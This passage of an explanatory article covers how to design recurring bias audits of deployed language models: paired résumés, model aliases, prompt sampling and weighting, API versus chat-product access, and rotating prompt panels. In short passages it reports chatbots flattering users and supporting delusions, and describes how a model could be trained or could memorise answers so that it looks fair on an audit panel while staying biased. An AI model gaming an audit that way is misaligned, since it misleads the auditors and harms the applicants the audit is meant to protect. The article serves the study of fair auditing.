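# Why recurring bias audits of deployed language models are hard to design: prompt sampling, simulated identities and model updates

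## What a recurring bias audit measures

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Companies use them to score job applications, answer patients' questions and sort loan applications. A bias audit tests whether a model's answers differ according to who a person appears to be. A recurring audit repeats the test every few months, sometimes at an interval set by law, to find out whether any difference has changed.

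An employer might send each job application to a language model that scores it from 0 to 100, and recruiters read the highest-scoring applications first. Once a quarter, an auditor sends pairs of applications to the same model. Both applications in a pair list the same schooling, jobs and skills, but one has a name common among White Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. If applications with one kind of name score higher on average, the name caused the difference. The employer wants to know whether that difference grew or shrank between the March and June audits.

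### How a request reaches the model

The employer uses a *served model*, one that a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google runs on its own computers and that customers can use only by sending requests. An outside auditor usually has the same access as a customer, sending text and receiving text in reply.

Each request includes a *model identifier*, which names the model that should answer. It also includes standing instructions from whoever built the software, commonly called the *system prompt*. In the example, these might tell the model to rate applicants for a sales post and return a single number. The input is one job application. OpenAI's documentation calls the instructions and input "developer" and "user" messages and compares them to a function and its arguments in programming. OpenAI gives the instructions priority over the input. A bias audit keeps the instructions fixed and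 changes one detail of the input.

A request can also set the model's *temperature*, the setting that has mattered most to auditors. AWS's *Request and Response*, a guide to using Anthropic's models on Amazon's cloud, defines it as the amount of randomness injected into the response, on a scale from 0 to 1 with 1 as the default. A model writes its answer piece by piece, drawing each piece from a list of likely continuations. Near temperature 0 it almost always draws the most likely one, so auditors have often chosen 0 to get repeatable answers. Some newer models no longer allow this. Anthropic returns an error when a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 sets any temperature but the default, and a user's error message in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, shows the same restriction on a GPT-5 model.

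The type of model identifier an auditor uses affects which model a repeated audit tests. A *dated snapshot* always refers to one fixed version of a model, while an *alias* is a name that the provider may redirect to a newer version. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot, and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent snapshot of that version. Google changes the model behind its "latest" names with every new release and gives two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's *Changelog* records such a change to chat-latest on August 6. An auditor who used an alias in March and again in June may have tested two different models under the same name.

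A model's name does not reliably show whether it refers to a fixed version. Since its 4.6 generation, Anthropic has left the date out of model names, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but is fixed. Even with a fixed version, Anthropic warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the identifier stays the same, and that these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

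### The correspondence experiment

Social scientists call a test that uses paired applications a *correspondence experiment*. The researcher sends decision-makers written applications that match except for a sign of the applicant's group, then compares the replies. Researchers in the United Kingdom were using this method by 1970. Most later work copies Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004).

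Between July 2001 and May 2002, the two economists answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Most advertisements received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, the economists randomly assigned a distinctively African-American name to one résumé and a distinctively White name to the other. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with African-American names 6.45%, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. Because the assignment was random, differences in skill could not explain the gap.

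Earlier American studies had sent pairs of trained actors to job interviews. Two actors differ in many ways besides race, they know the study's purpose, and they are expensive. Fictitious résumés avoid these problems, but Bertrand and Mullainathan describe other limits. A callback does not show whether the applicant would be offered the job. Some employers may not notice a name or connect it with race, and people with distinctive names do not represent everyone in their group. An audit of a language model has these limits too, as it measures a score rather than a job offer.

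Models are easier to test than employers in one respect. Separate requests to a deployed model normally share no memory, so an auditor can submit the same résumé under two names and compare the answers directly. An employer would notice the duplicate, so the economists had to send each employer different résumés and rely on averages.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, and had eight models rate the candidates from 1 to 5. The models rated the versions with women's names moderately higher than those with men's, and generally rated the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than the White ones. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language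 Models*, which summarises a later round of the study, reports differences in the same direction across 11 models.

Gaebler and colleagues also computed the measure that New York City prescribes for hiring tools, the *impact ratio*, which is the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects of the most favoured group. They used the unaltered applications and could not interpret the result. Real applicants differ in experience as well as in race, so an unequal ratio may reflect the model or the applicants, whereas matched files rule out differences between applicants.

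### The gap and its change

Suppose the audit at date t uses n pairs. Write aᵢ(t) for the score of the version of application i that signals group A, and bᵢ(t) for the version that signals group B. The *group gap* is the average difference over all pairs:

D(t) = (1/n) × Σ [aᵢ(t) − bᵢ(t)]

A positive D(t) means group A does better. The formula also covers yes-or-no decisions, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, sent 24,024 pairs of applications with White and Black names to each of fourteen models and asked for a one-word decision on whether to advance the candidate. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the White version got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black version did in 443. In the other pairs, about 94%, both versions got the same answer, so these pairs added nothing to the sum. The gap is therefore (953 − 443)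 / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

The change between two audits is D(t+1) − D(t). Suppose the auditor in the example finds mean scores of 71.5 for group A and 70.0 for group B in March, then 72.9 and 70.5 in June. The gap has grown from 1.5 points to 2.4, so the change is 0.9. Both averages also rose, but that alone is not a sign of bias. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, callbacks became rarer after September 11, 2001, but the racial gap did not change.

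Does the rise of 0.9 mean that the model now treats group B worse? Let G(M, T) be the gap that a model M would show on a test T if the auditor could repeat the test without end, where T covers the choice of prompts, the cues and the scoring. Each real audit returns G plus some chance error e. With M and T for March and M′ and T′ for June, the change splits into parts:

D(t+1) − D(t) = [G(M′, T) − G(M, T)] + [G(M′, T′) − G(M′, T)] + (e′ − e)

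The employer wants the first bracket, which is the difference between the June and March models on the same test. The second bracket is the effect of changing the test, and the auditor can be sure it is zero only if T′ equals T. Nobody can separate the two using only the published gaps. A single audit needs matched files on one day, and a claim about change also needs prompts, cues and scoring that match across both days.

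It also needs comparable access to the model, through the same route and with the same settings that the employer uses. Default settings can differ between versions. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, requests that don't set "effort", which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, run at medium on that model but ran at high on Claude Opus 5. If the employer's alias moved from one model to another in May, the June gap is still the right figure for June's applicants, but it would be wrong to report the change as one within a single model.

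Gao and colleagues used the same postings, names, instructions and answer format for every model, so the changes in the gap they measured come from the models. For three OpenAI models, the gap was +2.12 points (2023), −0.61 (2024) and −0.14 (2026), the last too small to distinguish from zero. The comparison's one weakness is how they accessed the models. They ran everything at temperature 0 and switched off the newest model's hidden reasoning, so they did not test that model as an employer would use it with reasoning left on.

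### Which differences count as bias

Bias here means a difference in outcome where identity should not matter. The auditor has to judge where it should not matter before sending any prompts. *Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models* (2025), a study from an American medical testing organisation, states that group membership should not influence how anyone interprets a test score unless the interpretation is explicitly designed to take it into account.

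The clearest examples of warranted differences come from medical advice. A woman and a man, both thirty, who report sudden pain low in the abdomen should not get identical answers, because only the woman could have a pregnancy outside the womb, which is dangerous. Advice on cancer screening differs by sex for similar reasons, and the correct answer to a question about a scholarship open only to women depends on who is asking. On such prompts, a model that showed no gap between groups would be wrong. Scoring applications for a sales job is simpler, because an employer may not properly use anything it infers from an applicant's name.

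The definition covers bias in either direction. Gao and colleagues found that most of the newer models they tested slightly favour Black names, and they count this as a failure of equal treatment, just like the older bias towards White names.

A gap of zero doesn't show that a model is unbiased. If the model favours group A by three points for sales posts and group B by three points for accounting posts, an even mix of the two averages to zero. Gaebler and colleagues point out that tests that vary only names can also miss bias. A system that deletes names before scoring would pass any such test, yet when the researchers removed names and pronouns from the teaching applications, language models could still infer race and gender from the rest.

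### What moves the gap when the bias stays the same

The audit's result can change from March to June because of the prompts, the identity cues, the scoring or chance, even if the model treats both groups exactly as before.

Suppose the model favours group A by three points on sales applications and shows no gap on accounting ones. If half of the March files and four fifths of the June files are for sales posts, the average gap grows from 1.5 to 2.4 points. The different mix of prompts accounts for the whole rise of 0.9, with no change in the model. Real gaps do vary with the task. GPT-3.5 favoured White names in the callback test of Gao and colleagues but rated minority candidates higher in the teaching applications of Gaebler and colleagues. In *Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models*, it had to pick one of two equally good pupils for a mathematics award, and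 it chose the pupil with the Black name in 66.5% of the cases where it made a choice. Several versions of the model were called GPT-3.5, so part of the disagreement may come from the studies using different versions. Rewording alone can matter much less. When Gaebler and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 four rewritten versions of their instructions, the gaps moved only slightly more than estimation error would explain.

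An auditor can signal a group through a name, a pronoun, a club membership or a turn of phrase, and the choice affects the size of the measured gap. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models 2,484 résumés in twelve versions each and had them estimate a salary. Estimates for the male versions were 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average. But the male and female versions also differed in descriptive wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns, those three cues accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap in cases where they had a detectable effect, and the wording accounted for the rest. An auditor who used all of these cues in March and only the name, title and pronouns in June could report that the gap had fallen by half even though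 the model had not changed.

**Scoring.** The employer in the example might compare groups by average score, by the share of applicants scoring above 75, or by the model's ranking. These measures can show different gaps. For example, a large difference between groups at the bottom of the scale changes the average but not the share above 75. Vohra and Ravikiran's study of hiring, lending and medicine, reviewed in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), found that the choice between rating and ranking the applicants had effects about as large as those of the names.

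Chance affects audit results because identical requests can return different scores, and a different sample of applications would give a different average. The size of this error depends on how much the within-pair differences vary and on the number of pairs. If the differences have a standard deviation of 10 points and there are 400 pairs, the standard error of one quarter's gap is 10/√400, or 0.5 points. If applications are drawn separately each quarter, the change between two quarters has a standard error of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.7 points. Two such audits of an unchanged model would differ by 0.9 points or more about one time in five.

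## Choosing prompts that stand for real use

Adding more pairs reduces chance error, but it doesn't correct for prompts that differ from what people actually send. An auditor who sends 10,000 pairs of invented sales applications gets a precise estimate of the gap for invented applications, which may differ from the gap for the employer's real applicants. To estimate the gap for real applicants, the auditor needs to draw the sample from a list or source of prompts, called a *sampling frame*, that resembles the employer's real requests.

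*Bring Your Own Prompts* (Bouchard, 2024) treats the prompts as part of what an audit tests. It defines a *use case* as a model and a population of prompts. By this definition, a model that scores job applications and summarises clinical notes has two use cases, and each needs its own audit.

### Where the prompts can come from

Researchers usually write the prompts themselves, often as templates with a blank for a name or a group. *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 90 bias tests from 77 papers. In 66% of the tests, researchers had written the prompts for the same paper or an earlier one, and 87% of the tests covered only English. Templates make it easy to build paired prompts because the researcher controls every word. But they cover only the biases their writer thought of, and few researchers asked anyone else to check their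 prompts.

Public benchmarks are fixed sets of test items that anyone can download, which makes results easy to compare. One well-known benchmark, BBQ (the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering), describes short scenes with people from different groups and asks questions about them. Often the scene gives no basis for choosing anyone, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, object that hardly anyone except a researcher would ask a model to guess whether an unnamed girl or boy is better at maths. Two benchmarks for the same field can also give the same model very different scores. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, rated models for fairness on 12 datasets, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 0.65 on one mental-health dataset and 0.10 on another.

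Public chat logs contain real wording, including typing errors. They mostly come from websites where visitors try out chatbots for free and agree to have their conversations published. These visitors are not typical users, and few of them are recruiters scoring hundreds of job applications.

The employer's best source is its own archive of applications, which has the right length, style and mix of posts. Gaebler and colleagues used files of this kind from a school district. But the archive leaves out people who never applied and any task the employer hasn't yet given to the model. Turning real files into pairs also takes work, because the auditor has to replace each applicant's name, and a women's college or church group listed further down the page may contradict the new name.

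Auditors can also have a language model write new prompts or rewrite real ones. These synthetic prompts are cheap, expose nobody's personal data and can cover rare cases. But they may be tidier than real applications, and they will lack anything in real prompts that the model doesn't reproduce.

### Weighting by use

Even with realistic prompts for every task, the auditor can get the overall gap wrong by mixing the tasks in the wrong proportions. Suppose the employer uses the model to score applications and to score written answers to interview questions. Group A scores 2 points higher than group B on applications and 3 points lower on interview answers. The auditor has plenty of old applications to hand, so 80% of the sample consists of applications:

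0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = +1.0

The audit therefore reports a gap in favour of group A. But the employer's records show that applications make up only 30% of requests:

0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.5

With the right proportions, the gap favours group B. The sign changes when the share of applications falls below 60%. In general, if Dₕ is the gap on task h and wₕ is that task's share of real requests, the overall gap is

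D = Σ wₕ × Dₕ

*Stratified sampling* lets the auditor use this formula with a sample that doesn't match the proportions in real use. The auditor divides the prompts into groups, called strata, draws a set number from each, and applies the weights afterwards. This helps most with rare uses. If 2% of requests concern applicants for senior posts, a simple random sample of 400 pairs will contain about eight of them. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap for senior posts has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is too large to be useful. Taking 100 of the 400 pairs from senior posts reduces that error to 1 point, while the standard error of the overall gap rises only from 0.50 to 0.57 points.

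The auditor also has to decide what to base the weights on. Weighting by requests rather than by applicants gives extra weight to an applicant whose file the recruiters submit five times. Mekky and colleagues instead weight by possible harm, counting datasets on medicine, law, recruitment and mental health three times, those on education, recommendation and translation twice, and those on news summaries and general chat once. The weights make little difference to GPT-4.1, whose 12 scores average 48.6 out of 100 without them and 47.6 with them. (The paper reports an unweighted score of 60.3, which doesn't match its own table.) Weighting by harm is a reasonable way to decide where to look hardest, but the resulting score no longer describes the average request.

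### Do short tests predict realistic ones?

Real prompts are hard to get, so a short standard test would be useful if it gave the same results as real prompts. Lum and colleagues checked this for stereotypes about gender and occupation, using seven models from two families, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Flan-PaLM.

The researchers adapted their short tests from existing benchmarks. In one, a physician hires a secretary because "he" or "she" has too many clients, and the model has to work out whom the pronoun refers to. A model that relies on stereotypes does better when the physician is "he". In another, the model continues a fragment such as "accountant is", and they compare the probabilities of male and female words.

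For the realistic tasks, the same models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary users for product designers, and simple paragraphs for people learning English. The tasks covered 40 occupations, half mostly male and half mostly female. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per occupation and task, and the researchers classified each text as male or female by its pronouns.

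They then calculated three scores. *Skew* is the share of male texts minus the share of female texts, averaged over occupations. *Neutrality* is the average size of that difference, regardless of direction. *Stereotype* is the share of texts that match the occupation's majority gender minus the share that go against it. The choice of score matters because a model that makes every engineer a man and every nurse a woman has a skew of 0 on those two jobs but the worst possible neutrality score, 1.

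Among the three Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on every short test. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in two of nine comparisons (three tasks with three scores each), fewer than the three expected from picking a model at random. The Flan-PaLM results were similar. Results also differed among the realistic tasks, so a test on bedtime stories would not have been a good guide to bias in user profiles either.

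Lum and colleagues tested only three or four models per family, too few to rule out a moderate relationship between short and realistic tests. They also had to write the realistic prompts themselves because there was little public data on how people use these models. Still, the short tests did not predict results on the realistic ones, so an auditor who wants to rely on a short test would need to show that it predicts results on the task being audited.

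Bouchard found a similar dependence on prompts in newer models. The experiment ran five models from OpenAI and Google on five sets of prompts, with about 25,000 responses for each combination:

- 1,000 sentence openings likely to provoke toxic text
- 1,000 harmless openings
- 1,000 dialogues to summarise
- 96 opinions about social groups, which the model had to agree or disagree with
- 78 pairs of open-ended prompts that differed only in the group they mentioned

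An automatic classifier rated 18.1% of GPT-4o's responses to the provocative openings as toxic, compared with 0.3% of its responses to the harmless ones. The choice of prompts could also reverse a comparison between models. GPT-4o-mini gave stereotyped responses about twice as often as GPT-4o on the opinions about groups (23.0% against 11.8%), but about a third as often on the open-ended pairs (2.5% against 7.7%).

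Bouchard concludes that results differ more between prompt sets than between models. Toxicity scores and the classifier's stereotype ratings fit this conclusion, but scores that count which words appear together changed much less between prompt sets. The prompt sets came from academic datasets, and one was included to provoke toxic output, so an employer's tasks would probably differ less from one another than these sets do.

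### Place, time and audience

Small details in a prompt can matter too. *Contextual StereoSet* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) keeps the test items the same but changes the setting. Each item offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated option, and the model picks the one that "most people would consider typical". A sentence before the item sets the scene with one of 12 countries, one of five years from 1990 to 2030, one of three styles of speech, and an observer who is either like or unlike the person in the scene. These combine into 360 settings for each of 50 items. A second test used fewer settings but 4,229 items, and the two tests together covered 13 models.

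Changing the observer from similar to dissimilar made DeepSeek v3.2 choose the stereotype 13.3 percentage points more often. The increase was 11.7 points for Grok 4.1, but the change had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.1 points). Setting the scene in 1990 instead of 2030 raised the rate of stereotyped choices by up to 9.1 points. Presenting the item as gossip raised the rate in five of the six models tested in all 360 settings, but lowered it for several Llama and Mistral models in the larger test.

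The test question is about what most people find typical, so a higher rate for 1990 may be an accurate view of the past. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that they measure how sensitive a model is to context and don't claim to measure harm. They also ran a few hiring trials, which they call exploratory, in which GPT-3.5 chose among three candidates with comparable qualifications. One candidate had a degree from Howard, a historically Black university, and experience in diversity leadership. GPT-3.5 picked that candidate about 20% of the time when the scene was set in 2024 and 2% when it was set in 1985.

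Leaving place and date out of the prompts can change an audit's results. On one type of item, Llama 3.1 8B chose the stereotype 16.6 points more often when the prompt gave no place or year than it did on average when the prompt gave both. If real applications include addresses and dates, the audit's applications should include them too, in roughly the same proportions.

### When synthetic text is good enough

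Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) reached a more encouraging result in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They put the names of politicians, countries and companies into sentences that a model had to classify, for example by whether a country's promises were credible. Each sentence contained enough evidence to determine the answer, so changing the name should not have changed the classification. GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentence templates per task. The audit covered 16 models, three languages and four phrasings of the instructions, and produced 1.9 billion data points.

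The researchers checked the synthetic sentences against real ones from news articles, tweets, financial texts and fact-checked statements. They replaced the names in the real sentences with blanks, had GPT-5.1 write synthetic sentences for the same tasks, and calculated how much each name raised or lowered a model's ratings in both kinds of text. For the two versions of Llama 3 70B in their main results, the correlations between real and synthetic text ranged from 0.74 to 0.98, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

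This is compatible with the findings of Lum and colleagues, because Elbouanani and colleagues changed the source of the text but kept the task the same, while Lum and colleagues changed the task from working out a pronoun to writing a story. When Elbouanani and colleagues compared tasks, they also found large differences. Israel, for example, scored above average on three tasks (0.149) and far below average when the model had to detect breaches of international law (−0.427). Synthetic applications may therefore be a fair substitute for real applications, but they can't show what the model does with interview answers.

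The check has limits for a hiring audit. It covered public figures and institutions, not the private people who apply for jobs, and it tested classification but not free writing. GPT-5.1 also rewrote some of the real sentences to remove clues about the person or company, which may have made them more like the synthetic ones. A high correlation shows only that the two kinds of text rank the names similarly. If three names raise ratings by 1, 2 and 3 points in real text and by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points in synthetic text, the correlation is perfect but every synthetic effect is half the true size. An auditor who needs to know the size of a gap can run a few hundred real applications alongside the synthetic ones and compare the two gaps for each task.

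### The programming interface and the chat product

Even realistic prompts can give the wrong answer if the auditor doesn't send them the way real users do. Most auditors use the provider's application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. This is the right route for auditing the employer, whose software also uses the API. But a jobseeker who asks ChatGPT for salary advice is using a consumer product, which puts hidden instructions before the question. The product may also draw on earlier conversations, search the web, pass the question to a different model, or filter the answer.

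For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat products. They sent each pair of questions within seconds of each other and repeated each question five times, between March and May 2026. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. On BBQ, average accuracy was 93.3% through the API and 91.1% in the chat products. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher on BBQ than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API but lower in ChatGPT.

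Other studies found larger differences in both directions. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared how readily models go along with the user. Three of the four models did so more in the chat product, but DeepSeek's moral judgements favoured the user far less often there. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorse pseudo-science and found gaps of more than 20 points between the API and the website.

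| Study | Measure | Model | API | Chat product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Correct answers on BBQ | GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Correct answers on BBQ | GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* | Moral judgement follows the user's side | DeepSeek | 82.3% | 43.0% |
| *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* | Endorsement of pseudo-science | GPT-4.1 | 34.7 | 12.6 |
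| *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* | Endorsement of pseudo-science | Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 35.7 |

Long conversations show the same inconsistency. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each between ChatGPT models and a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. For the API tests, they used the models that OpenAI provides for studying ChatGPT's behaviour. Harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, was nearly twice as common with ChatGPT-4o through the API as in the chat product, but ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the product. An auditor therefore can't correct API results by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

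The two routes can also change at different times, which is a particular problem for a recurring audit. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* found that the version of Grok on the social network X went from strongly endorsing pseudo-science to hardly endorsing it within three months. The score through the API stayed at 75 over the same period, so a quarterly audit through the API would have missed the change.

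Wang and colleagues tested whether an auditor could imitate the product by copying its settings. When they used hidden instructions that had become public, the average absolute difference in accuracy fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature and related settings had no significant effect, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of the combinations they tested. The remaining difference could come from layers that outsiders can't see, or from a different version of the model in the provider's product.

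These figures don't measure how much the route would change a gap between groups. BBQ accuracy counts right answers, and it can be the same whether or not two groups fare equally well. Wang and colleagues switched memory off and Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, so neither team tested memory, which probably holds the most information about who a user is.

Auditing the product directly is slow. To avoid overloading the services, Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 questions every three hours. At that rate, 400 pairs would take 16 hours for one model, without repeats. The providers' terms of service may also forbid automated use of their websites. As a compromise, auditors of a consumer product can run the full audit through the API and send a subset of the pairs through the product on the same day.

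### Who holds the real prompts

Providers and the companies that use their models hold nearly all the real prompts. According to Kirgis and colleagues, public information on how people use chatbots consists largely of a few reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, which outsiders have to take on trust. Bouchard notes that a chatbot open to anyone may have no known population of prompts to sample from, and recommends monitoring the responses as they come in.

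Privacy limits what these companies can share. Job applications contain addresses and work histories, and people tell chatbots about their health and their families. Deleting names is not enough, because an employer and a job title can identify someone. Even when a company runs the audit itself, sending an old application to the provider again under a different name makes another copy of the applicant's data, for a purpose the applicant probably never agreed to.

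An outside auditor can still do useful work without the texts. A company can more easily share the number of requests for each task, since it reveals little about any individual. The auditor can then write or generate prompts for each task and weight the results by those numbers, while the company's own staff run a small sample of real files to check that they show similar gaps.

The weights also go out of date. Kirgis and colleagues cite a September 2025 OpenAI analysis, which found that 70% of consumer ChatGPT use was unrelated to work and that this share had risen quickly over the previous year. A set of prompts that matched real use at the start of that year would have contained too many work tasks by the end.

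Suppose applications made up 70% of the employer's requests in March and 30% in June, while the gap stayed at +2 for applications and −3 for interview answers. The overall gap goes from +0.5 to −1.5 only because the mix changed, as with the sales and accounting posts earlier. The auditor can show this by calculating the June gap with each month's shares. June's shares give −1.5, the gap across the requests the model handled that month, while March's shares give +0.5, the same as in March, so the model's treatment of the two groups has not changed. This method stops working if the employer adds a third task in May, because the March audit has no gap for it.

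## Reusing or replacing prompts between audits

After building a realistic sample of prompts for March, an auditor must decide which prompts to send in June. The auditor can send the same set every quarter, called a fixed *prompt panel*, or draw new prompts from the sampling frame each time. A rotating panel keeps some prompts from the previous audit and replaces the rest, as labour-force surveys do with the households they interview.

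Reusing prompts makes a change in the model easier to detect. But a prompt that stays in use for years may end up in a model's training data, and it may stop resembling what real users send.

### How overlap reduces error

Suppose that in March the model favours group A by 8 points on one sales application and group B by 2 on another. If the model hasn't changed by June, it will probably show similar gaps on both. An auditor who reuses these applications compares each one with itself, so the differences between applications mostly cancel. If the auditor draws new applications instead, the differences between the old and new sets add error to the estimated change.

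The size of the saving follows from the variance of a difference. Each quarter, the auditor sends n pairs, and the gap varies from pair to pair with standard deviation s, so one quarter's average gap has a variance of s²/n. Let r be the correlation between a pair's gap in March and its gap in June, and let f be the share of pairs that the two audits have in common. If the auditor draws the pairs independently, only the f × n shared pairs link the two averages. Each of them adds r × s² to the covariance of the totals, and dividing by n² gives the covariance of the averages:

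Cov = (f × n × r × s²) / n² = f × r × s² / n

The variance of the change is the sum of the two quarterly variances minus twice this covariance:

Var = s²/n + s²/n − 2 × f × r × s²/n = (2s²/n)(1 − f × r)

If s = 5, n = 100 and r = 0.8 (illustrative values), the standard error of the change is √0.5, or about 0.71 points, with fresh samples, 0.55 if the auditor keeps half the pairs, and 0.32 with a fixed panel. The rise of 0.9 in the employer's gap, from 1.5 to 2.4, would be 1.3 standard errors with fresh samples, which could easily be chance, but 2.8 with a fixed panel. To match the fixed panel's precision with fresh samples, the auditor would need 500 pairs a quarter.

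The saving depends heavily on r:

| Share of pairs kept | r = 0.8 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Half | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Three quarters | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| All | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the gain from asking two models the same questions "free", because even unrelated models tend to agree on which questions are hard. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends paired comparisons in general. Both papers deal with scores on test questions, but a bias audit measures the gap between the scores of two versions of the same application. Subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of the application's strength. Much of what remains may be chance, so r could be far lower for gaps than for scores. After two audits, the auditor can estimate r for gaps from the pairs used in both.

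An estimate of r from a period when the model changed little may also be too high for the next period. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses the term *product drift* for cases where a provider replaces or removes the model behind an identifier. The new model may favour group A on different applications than the old one did, which would lower r and make the measured change less precise when the auditor most needs precision. The auditor should therefore calculate the standard error from the changes observed in each pair, not from the value of r assumed in planning.

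A fixed panel is also worse at measuring the average gap over a year. If the 100 pairs happen to overstate the gap in March, they'll probably overstate it in June, September and December too. With the same illustrative values, and a correlation of 0.8 between any two quarters, the average of four audits has a standard error of 0.46 points with a fixed panel and 0.25 with fresh samples.

### Rotating panels

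Statistical offices have long used rotating panels to get some of both benefits. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Basic CPS Household Nonresponse*, the bureau interviews each household in the Current Population Survey, which measures American employment, for four months, stops for eight, and then interviews it for four more. Three quarters of the sample stays the same from one month to the next, and half from one year to the next. An auditor can similarly rest some prompts and bring them back a year later. If the auditor instead replaced a quarter of the prompts for good every three months, none would remain to compare with the previous year.

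Cantwell (2008), in *Rotation Designs and Composite Estimation in Sample Surveys*, derives the same variances for no overlap, half overlap and full overlap. He writes that a correlation of 0.8 is realistic for employment, but that about 0.5 is closer for unemployment and other characteristics may have correlations of 0.2 or even 0.

Cantwell also shows how to estimate change more precisely with a half overlap. At a correlation of 0.8, the most precise estimate gives the kept half a weight of 5/6 and the other half 1/6. In the illustrative audit, this cuts the standard error from 0.55 to 0.41. Suppose the gap for the kept pairs is 1.4 in March and 2.0 in June, while the gap is 1.6 for the pairs used only in March and 2.8 for those used only in June. With equal weights, the gap rises from 1.5 to 2.4, a change of 0.9. With Cantwell's weights, the change is 0.7.

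An auditor who publishes gaps of 1.5 and 2.4 but a change of 0.7 will confuse readers, and statistical agencies usually require such figures to be consistent. Using the uneven weights for the gaps as well would make the figures consistent, but it would raise the standard error of June's gap from 0.50 to 0.60. Cantwell's compromise, *composite estimation*, also uses results from earlier rounds. In the example, it gives consistent figures, with a standard error of about 0.45 for both the gap and the change.

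Surveys rotate households partly to spare them the burden of answering repeatedly, which isn't a concern with a language model. They also do it because people who have answered a survey before may learn that certain answers lead to extra questions and start to avoid those answers, an effect known as *panel conditioning*. Reusing audit prompts carries a similar risk because, although a model retains no memory of last quarter's audit, its successor may have been trained on the prompts.

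### Prompts that leak or go out of date

Anyone who collects web pages for training can also collect the prompts an auditor has published. Even when the auditor publishes nothing, the provider receives the whole panel of prompts every quarter.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) offers strong evidence that public test items do enter training data. The researchers gave four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chatbots, a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out other questions and answers from the same tests that were not in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one of them, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. When the researchers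 marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last. None of the four models reproduced anything from HellaSwag or MATH-500, which are also public, so publication doesn't always lead to a leak.

These are tests of ability, where a leak raises the score. On a bias benchmark, a leak could make a model look fairer. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) warns that models may repeat memorised "safe" answers to public benchmarks such as BBQ. Because memorisation depends strongly on exact wording, the study changed the format of the questions, and it still found bias on BBQ. This suggests that memorised answers had not hidden all of the bias, though they may have hidden some.

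A pair of job applications has no correct answer to memorise, so it probably matters less if a model has seen the pair in training. But a developer who had the pairs could train a model to score both versions alike. The gap in scores would then shrink on the panel but might stay the same for real applicants.

Prompts can also go out of date without leaking. An application written in early 2026 might show that the applicant's last job has just ended. If the employer's software gives the model the current date, by 2028 the same applicant will appear to have been out of work for two years. The gap is the same in both versions of the pair, but the model may treat a long gap differently depending on the name. The auditor would then record a change caused by the later date.

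### Comparing kept and new prompts

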